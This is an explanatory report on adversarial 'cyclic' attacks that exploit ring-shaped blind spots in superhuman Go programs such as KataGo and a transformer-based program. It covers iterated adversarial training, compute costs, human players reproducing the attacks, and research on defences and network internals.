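The big adversary also beat older networks. Against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, it did better than the continuous adversary, even though the continuous adversary had trained for months against that network's immediate predecessors. So KataGo was probably already vulnerable to this attack in December, and the February update stopped the attacks it targeted without fixing the general problem with rings.

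Adversarial training helped somewhat. Each later cyclic adversary had a lower win rate against its own target than the original had against the undefended network. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that the defence complicates attacks and may narrow the range of attacks that work.

### What the attack and the defence each cost

The big adversary took 3,671 GPU-days to train, including the training of the two adversaries it was developed from. This is about 9% of the 41,511 GPU-days that Tseng and colleagues estimate for the May 2024 network. Their published formula gives about 38,300 GPU-days, which would put the share closer to 10%. A cyclic attack therefore took about the same share of the victim's training compute as it had in 2022.

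An attacker who already has the May 2023 adversary can reach the same result with much less compute. The last stage of training took only 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the victim. The researchers stopped while the win rate was still rising because each further increase in KataGo's search made the training games require more compute.

Tseng and colleagues doubt that KataGo became easier to attack between December and May, though the 1,098 GPU-days spent on the continuous adversary's last stage might suggest it. They attribute that adversary's slow progress to its long sequence of opponents and to bad luck in settling on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

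These percentages compare the attack's compute with all the compute used to train KataGo, nearly all of which went into making the program strong at ordinary Go. The defence used far less. By the same estimates, KataGo's training between December 2022 and May 2024 took about 18,400 GPU-days. If seeded games took as much compute as others, the attack positions accounted for about 15 GPU-days at a share of 0.08%, or about 55 at 0.3%. Even if the share was somewhat higher, the researchers' smallest retraining run used several times as much compute as all of KataGo's seeded games.

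The results therefore concern a very small amount of adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues claim only that it failed to remove the weakness at the scale KataGo used. KataGo's history doesn't show whether a larger share of attack positions would have worked better, though it might have, with some loss of ordinary strength.

### Changes without a control group

Even without a control group, the big adversary's wins prove that the May 2024 network misjudges certain rings, whatever the reason. KataGo is also widely used, and its developer knew about the attack and was trying to keep the program strong, so nobody can dismiss the weakness as a flaw in a defence built for a laboratory exercise.

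Cause is harder to establish, because several other things changed along with the seeded positions. In March 2023 Wu increased the search in KataGo's self-play games, from 1,500 visits to 2,000 for its most careful moves. The 18-block design arrived the same month, and a version with improved output heads followed in June. The networks also trained for longer. Nobody ran a second copy of KataGo with the same changes but no attack positions, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the defence.

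The adversaries also had different starting points, opponents and training budgets, so the rise from 47% to 65% and then 75% at 4,096 visits doesn't show that KataGo was getting worse. Some of that rise may reflect better attack training.

Testing a fixed adversary against successive networks is more useful. The continuous adversary beat the 18-block networks from March 2023 until early 2024, while KataGo kept training and playing more games from the older attack positions. The adversary's win rate fell substantially once positions from its own attack entered the training data. This is close to a controlled comparison, so the added positions very likely caused the fall. The evidence is weaker for the gift adversary, whose attack seems to have depended on details of one network. Ordinary training might have disrupted that attack by May even without the new positions.

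### Human players against the defended networks

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who had beaten undefended programs with the original cyclic attack, studied the new adversaries' games and tried to reproduce all three attacks without a computer's help. He tried each attack against the December 2023 network so that he could compare how difficult they were.

In March 2024 he won with the gift attack against KataGo at 1 visit. He kept his position solid to leave KataGo few threats, and prepared three places where it might give up stones. KataGo gave up two stones in one of them at move 193 and in another at move 215, which revived his largest dead group. He had to keep the score close, because in some earlier attempts KataGo was so far ahead that the gift didn't change the result.

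Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. Pelrine had the right shapes on the board, but KataGo never made the gift. Tseng and colleagues think the attack needs a balance that people can't judge precisely enough. KataGo plays valuable moves elsewhere if there are any, and otherwise it searches the area around the gift more closely and predicts what will happen.

The continuous adversary's attack was harder for a person to copy at low search, but it worked against higher search. Pelrine failed more than 20 times at 512 visits before he won in May 2024. In the failed games he had often built the ring and the shape inside it correctly, but KataGo detected the danger near the end. In the game he won, he combined the final threat to the ring with an ordinary one, playing a move that reduced the ring's liberties and also threatened to cut off a valuable string of stones attached to it. KataGo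 let him take those stones, then missed its last chance to save the ring. It made the same mistake when the researchers gave it 4,096 visits on the critical move. The continuous adversary doesn't seem to use this double threat, so it may rely on blind spots too subtle for a person to find in its games.

The big adversary's attack was the easiest of the three to carry out against a searching program. In July 2024 Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He aimed for a large group inside the ring and gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that KataGo would have to look further ahead to save itself. KataGo missed its last chance at move 232, when it could have forced a local stalemate that would have left it time to capture one of the surrounding groups. Pelrine completed the capture at move 253.

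These games don't test the positions that Wu added in February 2024, because the December network predates them. They do matter when interpreting how many GPU-days an attack takes, because once an adversary has found a way to win, a skilled player may need only the adversary's game records and some practice to use it.

### Networks and matches since May 2024

When Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's May 2024 network, the project had already begun moving to larger, 28-block networks, the first of which appears in its update log on 2 May 2024. The researchers left these out because their modified version of KataGo could not run them without further engineering. Two more strong networks followed in March and April 2026, both from an outside contributor working with the company ZhiziGo. The March network was trained mostly on KataGo's public data, which presumably includes the seeded games.

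The log runs to April 2026 and records no test of any of these networks against a trained adversary. No such test appears to have been published elsewhere, so it is unknown whether these networks still lose to cyclic attacks. KataGo's ratings don't show whether they do, because the ratings come from about two million games among its own networks, which may share the same weaknesses.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. He received a two-stone handicap, which The Korea Times said was worth 18.5 points and gave him an initial 99% chance of winning. The reports give no exact visit count, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says there was a limit of 20 seconds per move, in which KataGo could reportedly consider 26,000 variations.

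Everything known about the match suggests that Shin played ordinary, strong Go. He lost the first game after KataGo surprised him with an unfamiliar opening move. He won the second by 4.5 points, after playing a sequence of more than 50 standard moves without error and then winning a fight in the centre. He won the third by 11.5 points with cautious, territorial play. Shin said before the match that players could once lure an AI into mistakes but now had to meet it with skill (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*).

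In an interview for Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), Shin said he had played defensively because KataGo always chooses the move it rates highest. He also observed that it takes no desperate risks when behind, which helps an opponent who starts with a lead. But none of the accounts mentions a captured ring or a gift of two stones. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with the same handicap.

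Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to the AlphaGo program in 2017, made a much bolder claim in a livestream a month later, in August 2026. He said that people could now beat the strongest Go programs on a full-size board by exploiting a bug rather than by playing better. ifeng's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) summarises the method as pretending to be a hopeless player and making chaotic moves that the program follows until it collapses. Ke added that he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the method at the time.

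NetEase's *柯洁：人类能赢围棋AI了！* (2026) traces the technique to Shibano Ryunosuke, a Japanese professional and programmer who studies such weaknesses. Ke said that Shibano could even give a program a nine-stone head start and win, and that another professional, Jiang Weijie, had once shown him a crushing win over a top program. The NetEase post's own description reverses the handicap, giving the human the nine stones. Users of the two sites wrote both posts, not their newsrooms.

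Ke's account is plausible, since Pelrine had already given an undefended version of KataGo nine stones and won. But it is weak evidence about the defended networks. According to NetEase, Shibano's wins came against older versions of KataGo and Fine Art, and neither post gives a game record, network version or number of visits for any of the games.

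## Controlled experiment: nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's own training devoted a tiny share of its games to the cyclic attack, and several other things changed at the same time. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they controlled the starting network, the share of adversarial games and the attackers. They put the undefended 2022 network through nine rounds of iterated adversarial training. The resulting network beat nearly every attack it had trained on, but new adversaries still defeated it by capturing rings of stones.

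### The procedure

The victim plays whole games against a trained adversary, whereas Wu's method starts from hand-picked positions. This uses games less efficiently, because each one has to reach the dangerous stage before the victim can learn from it. But the procedure requires no knowledge of Go, and a new adversary can produce positions that no person thought of.

Write $v_n$ for the victim after $n$ rounds and $a_n$ for the adversary trained against it. The starting victim $v_0$ is the undefended KataGo network, and $a_0$ is the original cyclic adversary. Round $n$ then goes as follows:

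1. The researchers copy $v_{n-1}$ and continue its training. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of $a_{n-1}$ and 82% against itself.
2. They stop when its win rate against $a_{n-1}$ levels off, and pick by hand a version from a stretch of training where the win rate was high and steady. This is $v_n$.
3. They copy $a_{n-1}$ and train it by victim-play against $v_n$, giving the victim more visits as the adversary improves.
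4. They stop when the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when the round has used up its compute. This is $a_n$.

The self-play games are meant to preserve ordinary strength. Each yields twice as much training data for the policy head as a game against the adversary, because the network learns from both sides' moves instead of only its own. The 82% of games that are self-play therefore supply about 90% of that data. Tseng and colleagues chose this mix after trying shares of self-play data from 25% to 99%. With 80% or less, the network often did much worse against a frozen copy of its former self. With 95% or more, it was slower to learn to beat the adversary. The researchers also cut the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to a tenth of KataGo's default, because the default made the network much weaker at first.

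In these games the victim searched with 300 visits and the adversary with 600. About half of the adversary's visits ran the victim's network to predict its replies, and the other half ran the adversary's own, much smaller network. The two sides therefore used similar amounts of computation.

### Why the victim keeps its old games

A victim that trained only against the latest adversary might forget how to beat earlier ones, so the nine rounds could repeat the same attacks and defences.

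KataGo trains on a sliding window of recent data, so older games drop out as new ones arrive. Tseng and colleagues started with a window of 68 million positions, to match the one KataGo had used for $v_0$. It was large enough to hold the games from every round of defence, so $v_9$ was still training on games against $a_0$ while it learned to resist $a_8$. The researchers hadn't planned this, but they think it helped each victim keep beating all the adversaries from earlier rounds.

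The adversaries had a smaller window of training games, and in every round the previous round's games had dropped out of it within 132 million training steps. The adversaries could still beat older victims, and the last one, $a_9$, beat every victim in the series even at 4,096 visits. Since it had kept no games against the older networks, it was probably exploiting an error they all shared. That error seems to predate the nine rounds of defence and to have survived them.

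### What each round achieved

With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on. The first victim stopped improving after 14 GPU-days, but the researchers trained it for 61 in total, hoping for a consistent 100% win rate. Victims rarely achieved this in any round, even though the adversaries played badly by ordinary standards. With 16 visits the victims still lost a significant share of games, and with 4 visits they remained easy to beat.

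| Round | Victim's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The adversaries progressed much more slowly from the fifth round on, and those of rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their own victims at 16 visits or more. Tseng and colleagues think it more likely that these three adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that worked a little than that $v_5$, $v_6$ and $v_8$ were especially robust, because $a_9$ beats all three victims.

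The weak adversaries probably also made the later rounds of defence less useful. When $v_9$ trained against $a_8$, its win rate at 300 visits stayed at about 97% throughout the round, though its win rate at 8 visits rose from 49% to 74%. The victims of rounds 6 and 7 also trained against adversaries that had struggled against a searching opponent. So in three of the last four rounds, the victim had few losses to learn from at the search budget it trained with. Tseng and colleagues say it isn't clear that defending against such weak adversaries helps.

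### Why attacks took 18 times the compute

Training the nine adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days needed to train the nine victims. Most of the difference arose because the adversaries trained for 14 times as many steps (3,587 million versus 256 million). Each step of adversary training also used about 30% more compute.

The victim has the easier task. It already plays superhuman Go, and it trains against a fixed opponent that keeps setting up the same kind of mistake, so it can learn a lot from each loss. The adversary has to find a new way to beat an opponent that has just learned to refute its old one, and it learns little from the results while it loses nearly every game.

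The fourth round shows how slow it can be to train an adversary. The researchers first trained it against an unfinished version of $v_4$, then against the finished version at 64 visits, where it won 3% of its games and did not appear to be improving. More training against the unfinished version raised its win rate at 64 visits to only 5%. It made better progress once they started the finished version at 4 visits and gradually raised the number. They suspect that 420 of the round's 1,195 GPU-days were unnecessary.

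Without those 420 GPU-days the ratio would be about 17. The 238 GPU-days listed for the first adversary are an estimate for an efficient set-up. The actual run took 703 because of a poor software setting, and using that figure would raise the ratio to about 20. Either way, the search for attacks used roughly 95% of the experiment's compute and limited how many rounds the researchers could run.

### Three attacks on the final victim

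The researchers made $a_9$ to test $v_9$ and trained no victim against it. $a_9$ won 59% of its games against $v_9$ at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

This adversary descended from eight others that had trained against earlier versions of the victim, an advantage that an outside attacker would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries that never played against $v_1$ to $v_8$. They started the atari adversary from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. They started the stall adversary from the finished original and trained it for another 211 GPU-days.

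| Adversary | Total training (GPU-days) | Share of the victim's compute | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_9$ | 7,337 | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| $a_9$ | 7,337 | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Atari | 1,401 | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Atari | 1,401 | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Stall | 2,434 | 9% | 512 | 91% |
| Stall | 2,434 | 9% | 4,096 | 5% |

Most of the attack compute is counted in both of the totals used to calculate the compute percentages. The total for $a_9$ includes the original adversary and all nine rounds of attack, and the victim's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes KataGo's original training and every adversary up to $a_8$. The last stage of training $a_9$ took 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4% of the victim's total, but an attacker would need a copy of $a_8$ to start there.

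Breaking the defence took little compute at 512 visits, where KataGo is already superhuman. The atari adversary was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the undefended network. This may be partly because its training schedule was more direct, since the original adversary had first trained against a long series of weaker networks.

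Both fresh adversaries searched slightly more than the victim in these tests, with 600 visits against 512, but that doesn't explain their wins. The stall adversary won as often as before when the researchers cut its search to 64 visits. The atari adversary won 13% of games with no search.

The victim did much better against the fresh attacks when it used more search. The original adversary still won most of its games against the undefended network at ten million visits, whereas the atari adversary could not win at 8,192. Of the attacks known to work against $v_9$ at high search budgets, $a_9$ took the least compute, but still more than three times as much as the original adversary. The nine rounds therefore seem to have increased the compute needed to find such attacks, though these figures are only upper limits on what an attacker would need.

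With longer training, the atari attack might also have worked against more search. Progress had stalled, but the original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked against deep search. An adversary can also beat deep search without training against it, as $a_9$ did after facing at most 512 visits in training.

Tseng and colleagues could not work out what makes an attack carry over to higher search budgets. They suggest that more training may help, or that the adversary's starting point may matter. The stall adversary began from an attack that already worked at high search, so they expected it to do better there than the atari adversary. It didn't, although the big adversary, which they trained in a similar way against KataGo's May 2024 network, did.

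### How the attacks differ on the board

Every adversary in the nine rounds won by capturing a ring, and so did the atari and stall adversaries. The rings differed in size, position and, most of all, the stones they enclosed. The first adversary, $a_1$, built a small living group inside the ring and let the ring have an eye, while $a_2$ built a very large group inside its ring.

Most of the adversaries placed the inside group early and let the victim take the territory around it. Adversaries $a_4$ to $a_6$ instead claimed territory of their own, with the future inside group at its edge. The victim moved in, cut that group off and closed a ring around it. The inside groups of $a_7$ and $a_8$ contained kos, places where the players can take turns capturing a single stone. By the end of training, $a_9$ had settled on a diamond of four stones.

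*Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, describes a game in which the adversary $a_9$ beat the final victim at 65,536 visits. The adversary completed its diamond at move 39, and by move 80 the victim had closed a ring around it. The adversary then let the ring grow while slowly surrounding it. By move 193 the ring was beyond saving, and the adversary captured it at move 231.

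The atari adversary is named after the Go term for stones with only one liberty left. It leaves many of its own stones in that state, so the victim could capture them at any time. It also gets the victim to build bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. Players normally value this shape because if the opponent plays on one of those points, the owner can play on the other to connect the pairs.

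In the sample game, the victim formed its first bamboo joint at move 24, and by move 102 it had a large ring. The adversary spent more than a hundred moves enclosing it and at move 217 threatened to split the joints. The victim connected at moves 218 and 220, each time filling one of the ring's own liberties. After another mistake at move 222, the adversary captured the whole group. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari.

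The stall adversary begins by passing, and in its sample game it placed no stone until move 9. When it plays Black, this works only because a default KataGo setting stops the victim from passing in reply. Such a pass would end the game, and White would win on its extra points. Tseng and colleagues expect they would have found a different attack with the setting off.

It isn't clear what the passes achieve. The unusually empty board may confuse the network. The passes may also help the adversary build long groups near the edge, which leave the victim many small profitable moves while the adversary surrounds the ring. The inside group looks much like the one in the original attack. In the sample game, the victim could have saved its ring at move 232 by attacking a group in the corner, but it played elsewhere.

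A human can stop almost all of these attacks by capturing the inside group before the ring runs out of liberties. That group has few liberties and cannot escape, so its exact shape hardly matters. Against the atari adversary, the human only has to avoid filling the ring's last liberty. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur would get these decisions right almost every time, and that someone who could beat one cyclic attack would almost certainly know how to beat the others. By their measure of human robustness, the final victim fails, as the undefended network did.

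### The loss of ordinary strength

All nine defended networks were slightly weaker than the original at normal Go. When the undefended network, $v_0$, played the final defended network, $v_9$, with 4,096 visits each, $v_0$ won 66% of the games. The researchers put the gap at 107 Elo points, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of games. They estimate $v_9$'s rating at 5,017, compared with 3,877 for the highest rating any human had reached.

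Adversarial games probably aren't the only cause of the victim's lost strength. To simplify the experiment, the researchers trained under a single set of rules and left out several features of KataGo's usual self-play, including handicap games. The victim also used 300 visits per move in training, while KataGo's main run used at least 1,500 for its most careful moves.

Anyone mainly worried about deliberate attacks would readily accept the loss in exchange for a program that resisted them, but new attacks still beat $v_9$.

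### Too little generalisation or too few attacks

By round 9 the victim had trained against nine different adversaries, all of which relied on rings. Tseng and colleagues conclude in the peer-reviewed version of their paper that the network failed to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn, even though that feature decided many training games. On this view, adversarial training taught the network to handle particular kinds of ring without teaching it the general rule.

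KataGo's developer, commenting on the results in the LessWrong discussion *Beyond the board*, explains why the general rule might be hard for a network to learn. Fights around a ring come in an enormous number of combinations. The ring may have a large eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and the ring may be racing to capture a group outside it. Ordinary self-play covers capturing races fairly well but produces few rings, and the network doesn't carry over enough of what it learns from other races to those involving rings. He expects any single adversary to find one or two of the resulting flaws more or less by chance and then keep exploiting them.

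The same facts allow a more hopeful reading. If each adversary exposes only one or two flaws, nine adversaries are a very small sample, and they were less varied than nine independent ones because each began as a copy of the last. Training the victims also took only 282 GPU-days, about 1.3% of KataGo's original training. Since the victims needed so little training to resist fixed attacks, Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of them might fully defend a Go program.

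The continuous adversary played no part in the nine rounds, but the victims got steadily better at beating it up to $v_4$ and then stopped improving. The early gains show that training on some rings helps against others. The later halt could mean that this kind of generalisation had reached its limit. But the adversaries in the experiment were getting weaker at about the same time, so the victims may have had less to learn from.

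In the reverse test, $a_9$ had no further training and won 66% of its games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. That network had trained on a different selection of ring positions, some chosen by people, but it shared at least part of the weakness.

The experiment was too short to show that training against a larger collection of attacks would fail, but it does show that collecting them this way would take a great deal of compute. At the average of about 570 GPU-days per adversary, a hundred more would take about 57,000 GPU-days, well above the estimate for training KataGo's May 2024 network. If there are as many kinds of ring fight as KataGo's developer believes, even a hundred adversaries could miss most of them. A workable defence would probably need attacks that take much less compute to produce, better generalisation from each one, or both.

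A collection of ring attacks would also not fix other weaknesses, such as the one behind the gift attack. KataGo's developer found that the network's raw predictions in gift-attack positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that the network has learned that the shape is harmless, as it usually is in ordinary games, but has not learned the rare case where the rule reverses the result.

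### Proposals for better generalisation

Tseng and colleagues propose looking for attack methods that produce many varied adversaries with less compute, so that a victim can train against far more of them. They also want to get more protection from each attack, and suggest doing so through relaxed and latent adversarial training. Other options they mention are training against populations of opponents and using defences that keep updating the program while someone tries to learn how to exploit it.

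Relaxed adversarial training, which Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger described in 2019, makes the attacker's job easier. The attacker only has to describe a kind of situation in which the system would fail, rather than produce an actual input that makes it fail, as in the ordinary method. The trainer then penalises the system if it would behave badly in that situation. In Go, the attacker might describe a ring that is short of liberties without finding the two hundred moves needed to reach one. But the trainer must be able to tell how the network would behave in a situation that nobody has constructed, which probably requires a much better understanding of the network's internal workings.

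Latent adversarial training changes the network's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and leaves the input alone. Split the network into its early layers $g_\theta$ and its later layers $h_\theta$. Training then aims at

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(h_\theta(g_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct output and $\delta$ is a change to the activations, of size at most $\epsilon$. An attacker can't alter a word by a tiny amount, but *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) describes earlier studies that trained language classifiers against such changes to their activations, calculated from the network's own gradients, to make them more robust and better at generalising.

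Go has the same difficulty as language, since a point on the board either holds a stone or doesn't. The trainer could find a damaging $\delta$ with a few gradient steps, without hundreds of GPU-days of victim-play. If the network has some internal estimate of whether a group is safe, one change to that estimate might have the same effect as many different rings. But many internal changes won't match any position that can occur in a game, and training against those could weaken ordinary play without any benefit. The method may also help little if the network has no internal feature for rings that a small change could affect.

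Tseng and colleagues tried neither method on KataGo, and no later test of latent adversarial training in a game seems to have been published.

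## Experiment: changing the network or giving it more time to search

After nine rounds of adversarial training, the defended KataGo network still lost to new arrangements of the same ring. Its kind of neural network may be badly suited to learning what a ring is, in which case a different network might help more than further examples. The network's mistakes might also matter less if the program searched far enough ahead to detect the capture. Researchers tested both ideas. A Go program with a very different network developed the same weakness, and extra search stopped some attacks but had much less effect on others.

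### Two explanations for the blind spot

The cyclic attack works on at least six strong programs, including KataGo. Tseng and colleagues think it is more likely that the programs misjudge rings for a shared reason than that each has its own. As far as outsiders can tell, all six use convolutional networks and similar training based on self-play.

In a convolutional network, each layer computes new values for a point from the previous layer's values at that point and its close neighbours. Information about one end of a long group therefore takes many layers to reach the other end. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested in 2023 that such a network may learn a local method of judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on larger groups. According to Wang and colleagues, he also suggested that programs struggle with groups that loop back on themselves instead of branching like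 a tree.

A local method of counting liberties could go wrong on a ring. Suppose each stone adds its own liberties to a running total and passes it to the next stone in the group. In a line of stones, the totals from the two ends cover every liberty once. But in a ring, a total can go all the way round and count the same liberties again, so a ring with three liberties might look as safe as a group with ten. This is only an illustration, not a finding about KataGo's network.

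The other explanation is that the training games cause the blind spot, because self-play seldom produces rings and tends to confirm the network's mistakes about them. A program that learned by self-play but had no convolutions would help to separate the two explanations. It should have no special trouble with rings if convolutions cause the blind spot, but should lose to the same attack if the training games do.

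### A Go program without convolutions

Tseng and colleagues built such a program with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition that divides its input into patches, here two-by-two squares of board points. In every layer, information can pass directly between any two patches. The researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with 16 transformer layers and kept its inputs, output heads and search.

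The program trained only on games that transformer networks had played against themselves. Training on KataGo's games might have given it the same mistake. The researchers started with a 4-layer network, which could produce games quickly, and then moved to 8 and finally 16 layers. Each larger network first trained on games from its predecessors and then began self-play. They estimated that this required 563 GPU-days of compute, but the actual run took 1,247 because they ran the networks at a higher numerical precision than necessary.

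Transformers seem less suited to Go than convolutional networks. For comparison, the researchers trained a small convolutional network with the same settings for 121 GPU-days. It was about as strong as the 8-layer transformer, which had five times as many parameters and trained for longer.

The 16-layer program made up for this with more search. Its estimated rating was 3,863 at 32,768 visits per move, just below the highest rating any human had reached, and 3,974 at 65,536 visits. It played 1,000 ranked games on the Go server KGS and reached ninth place at its peak. It also beat the professional Yilun Yang, lost to another professional, Ryan Li, and won a rematch with Li, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on the attack project's website.

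Li won the first game after playing the Flying Dagger, an opening that KataGo had needed seeded games to learn. The transformer was trained without such games and developed a similar weakness. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the rematch.

### The attack on the transformer

The original cyclic adversary had trained only against convolutional networks, but it beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without further training. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it could hardly have won these games by playing well. In the four wins shown on the project's website, its margins ranged from 86.5 to 130.5 points.

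Tseng and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the transformer, gradually raising the transformer's search to 2,048 visits. The retrained adversary won 78% of its games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The adversary tended to build small groups inside the ring and fill most of the board with stones.

In one of these games, the transformer captured the adversary's inside group, which normally saves a ring, but still lost. The adversary claimed the centre at move 17 and had its inside group in place by move 49. The transformer completed a ring around it at move 248 and captured the inside group at move 255. The adversary then moved back into the empty space and set up a new inside group. By move 283 nothing could save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

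Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur on the research team, also played without a computer's help and beat the transformer at 65,536 visits. He used a square inside group like those in some of the original adversary's wins, and gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties. According to the researchers, this attack was easier than any of his attacks on the defended KataGo networks.

The retrained adversary was also very successful against the small convolutional network, which it had never trained against, so its attack didn't depend on a peculiarity of transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and the weakness showed no sign of disappearing as they grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which may mean that transformers are slightly more robust than convolutional networks of the same strength.

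Vulnerability also fell whenever the researchers switched to a larger transformer, because the new network began with random weights. It rose again quickly as the new network trained on its predecessor's games. We would expect this if the network learned the blind spot from those games, though it was also learning everything else about Go from them.

### How much the transformer test rules out

The test shows that the blind spot can occur without convolutions. Network design could still matter, because the program had only 16 layers and judging a ring might take more steps of computation than that.

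Tseng and colleagues looked for signs of this on smaller boards, where a network needs fewer steps to take in the whole position. The adversary still exploited the transformer on 13 by 13 boards. They also built an 11 by 11 position in which Black was winning because White's ring was doomed. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they changed one stone and broke the ring, this fell to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, it judged the original position correctly, giving White a 6.5% chance. The researchers conclude that a few more layers would probably not help, but they don't rule out a much deeper transformer or some other design.

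The program had also trained with less than 3% of the compute used for the undefended KataGo network. It had not reached the limit of its design, since another 16-layer transformer, which the researchers trained on KataGo's games, was an estimated 277 rating points stronger. Longer self-play would probably have produced a better player, but there is little reason in the results so far to expect a more robust one, because vulnerability grew along with strength.

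The transformer was only lightly trained, yet retraining the adversary took an estimated 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's own training compute. Including the original adversary's training, the attack took more than four times as much compute as training the victim. Measured by training-compute robustness, this is a much weaker result than the attacks on KataGo. It is still evidence against the program's human robustness, because an amateur would have avoided the mistakes.

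The most important limit is that the transformer had no adversarial training. The experiment shows that self-play can produce the blind spot in a second kind of network, but not how well that network would learn from examples of rings. A transformer might make the same mistake as KataGo after ordinary self-play but generalise much better from a few thousand attack positions.

### Mixing the two designs

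Some evidence suggests that transformer layers do help with rings. In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional blocks, which recognise local patterns, with transformer blocks, which have access to the whole board, to combine the strengths of both in one network.

They first compared different arrangements of convolutional and transformer blocks on 9 by 9 boards, using six-block networks trained by self-play. Against three small KataGo networks, an all-convolutional network won 63% of its games and an all-transformer network won 46%. The best mixture, which repeated a pattern of two convolutional blocks and one transformer block, won 69%.

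For the full-size board, they trained two ten-block networks, one convolutional and one mixed. Each network then played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions containing rings, taken from games that Wang and colleagues had published. The adversary succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network did better in all 24 positions, but its results varied a lot, as it never lost to the attack from one position and lost half the time from another.

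The researchers also had both networks predict who would end up owning points on these boards, with 1 for Black and −1 for White. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Predicting 0, or undecided, everywhere would have given an error of at most 1. So the mixed network's predictions were less often confidently wrong, but they were still poor.

Wu and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against their network in this test, and they say they are uncertain whether the network could resist other kinds of attack. KataGo's defended networks and the all-transformer program also did well against the original adversary but then lost to retrained ones.

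The convolutional network's results also complicate the explanation based on self-play. For the full-size board, Wu and colleagues trained both networks on a million games between strong human amateurs, because self-play would have taken too much computation. The convolutional network had never learned from self-play, yet it lost most of its games from the ring positions. A shortage of instructive rings in the training data may be enough to cause the weakness, whether the games come from self-play or from humans. Strong human players would usually notice the danger and save the ring, so their games presumably include few such captures.

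### Evidence from inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the blind spot in KataGo's internal activations. They made pairs of nearly identical positions, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other, by moving one stone a single space or changing the colour of one or two stones. The change hardly affected the score, the best move or the safety of any group, but it dramatically altered many KataGo networks' evaluations.

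The 40-block network the researchers attacked has 256 channels in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. Earlier layers showed no comparable change. The same channels stood out when they gave a single ring position to the undefended network and to one that had trained on attack positions. As a check, they changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

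The network's internal state therefore depends on whether a ring is closed, and adversarial training affects the same part of it. But these channels may not represent rings as such. When the ring was alive and KataGo's favourable judgement was correct, the channels changed less. They also covered the whole board and switched sign depending on whose turn it was. They could simply be part of the network's estimate of who is winning, which is wrong by layer 26.

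Wang and colleagues doubt that the error begins at layer 26. The defended networks' activations started to differ strongly from the undefended network's around layer 21. They examined only a few positions. They did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement would change, but they suggest layer 26 as a possible place to try this.

### What more search can correct

Search could protect a program even if its network never learned to judge rings. With unlimited search, a program would follow every line of play to the end and make no mistakes. Real programs have limited search, so it matters how quickly extra visits help. To judge inference-compute robustness, Tseng and colleagues compared how much the victim gained from extra visits against an adversary with how much it gained against a copy of itself whose search budget stayed fixed.

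The undefended network shows how far apart the two can be. By the researchers' estimates, going from 1 visit to 4,096 raised its rating by about 2,400 points. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a lead of $d$ points wins a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of its games. If the formula held over such a large gap, the network would lose to its one-visit self about once in a million games. Against the original cyclic adversary, the same increase in search raised its win rate from zero to less than 3%.

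The defended networks show a milder form of the same pattern. They needed more visits to beat the strongest cyclic adversaries than to beat a copy of themselves, but their results against the gift and atari adversaries improved about as fast as one would hope.

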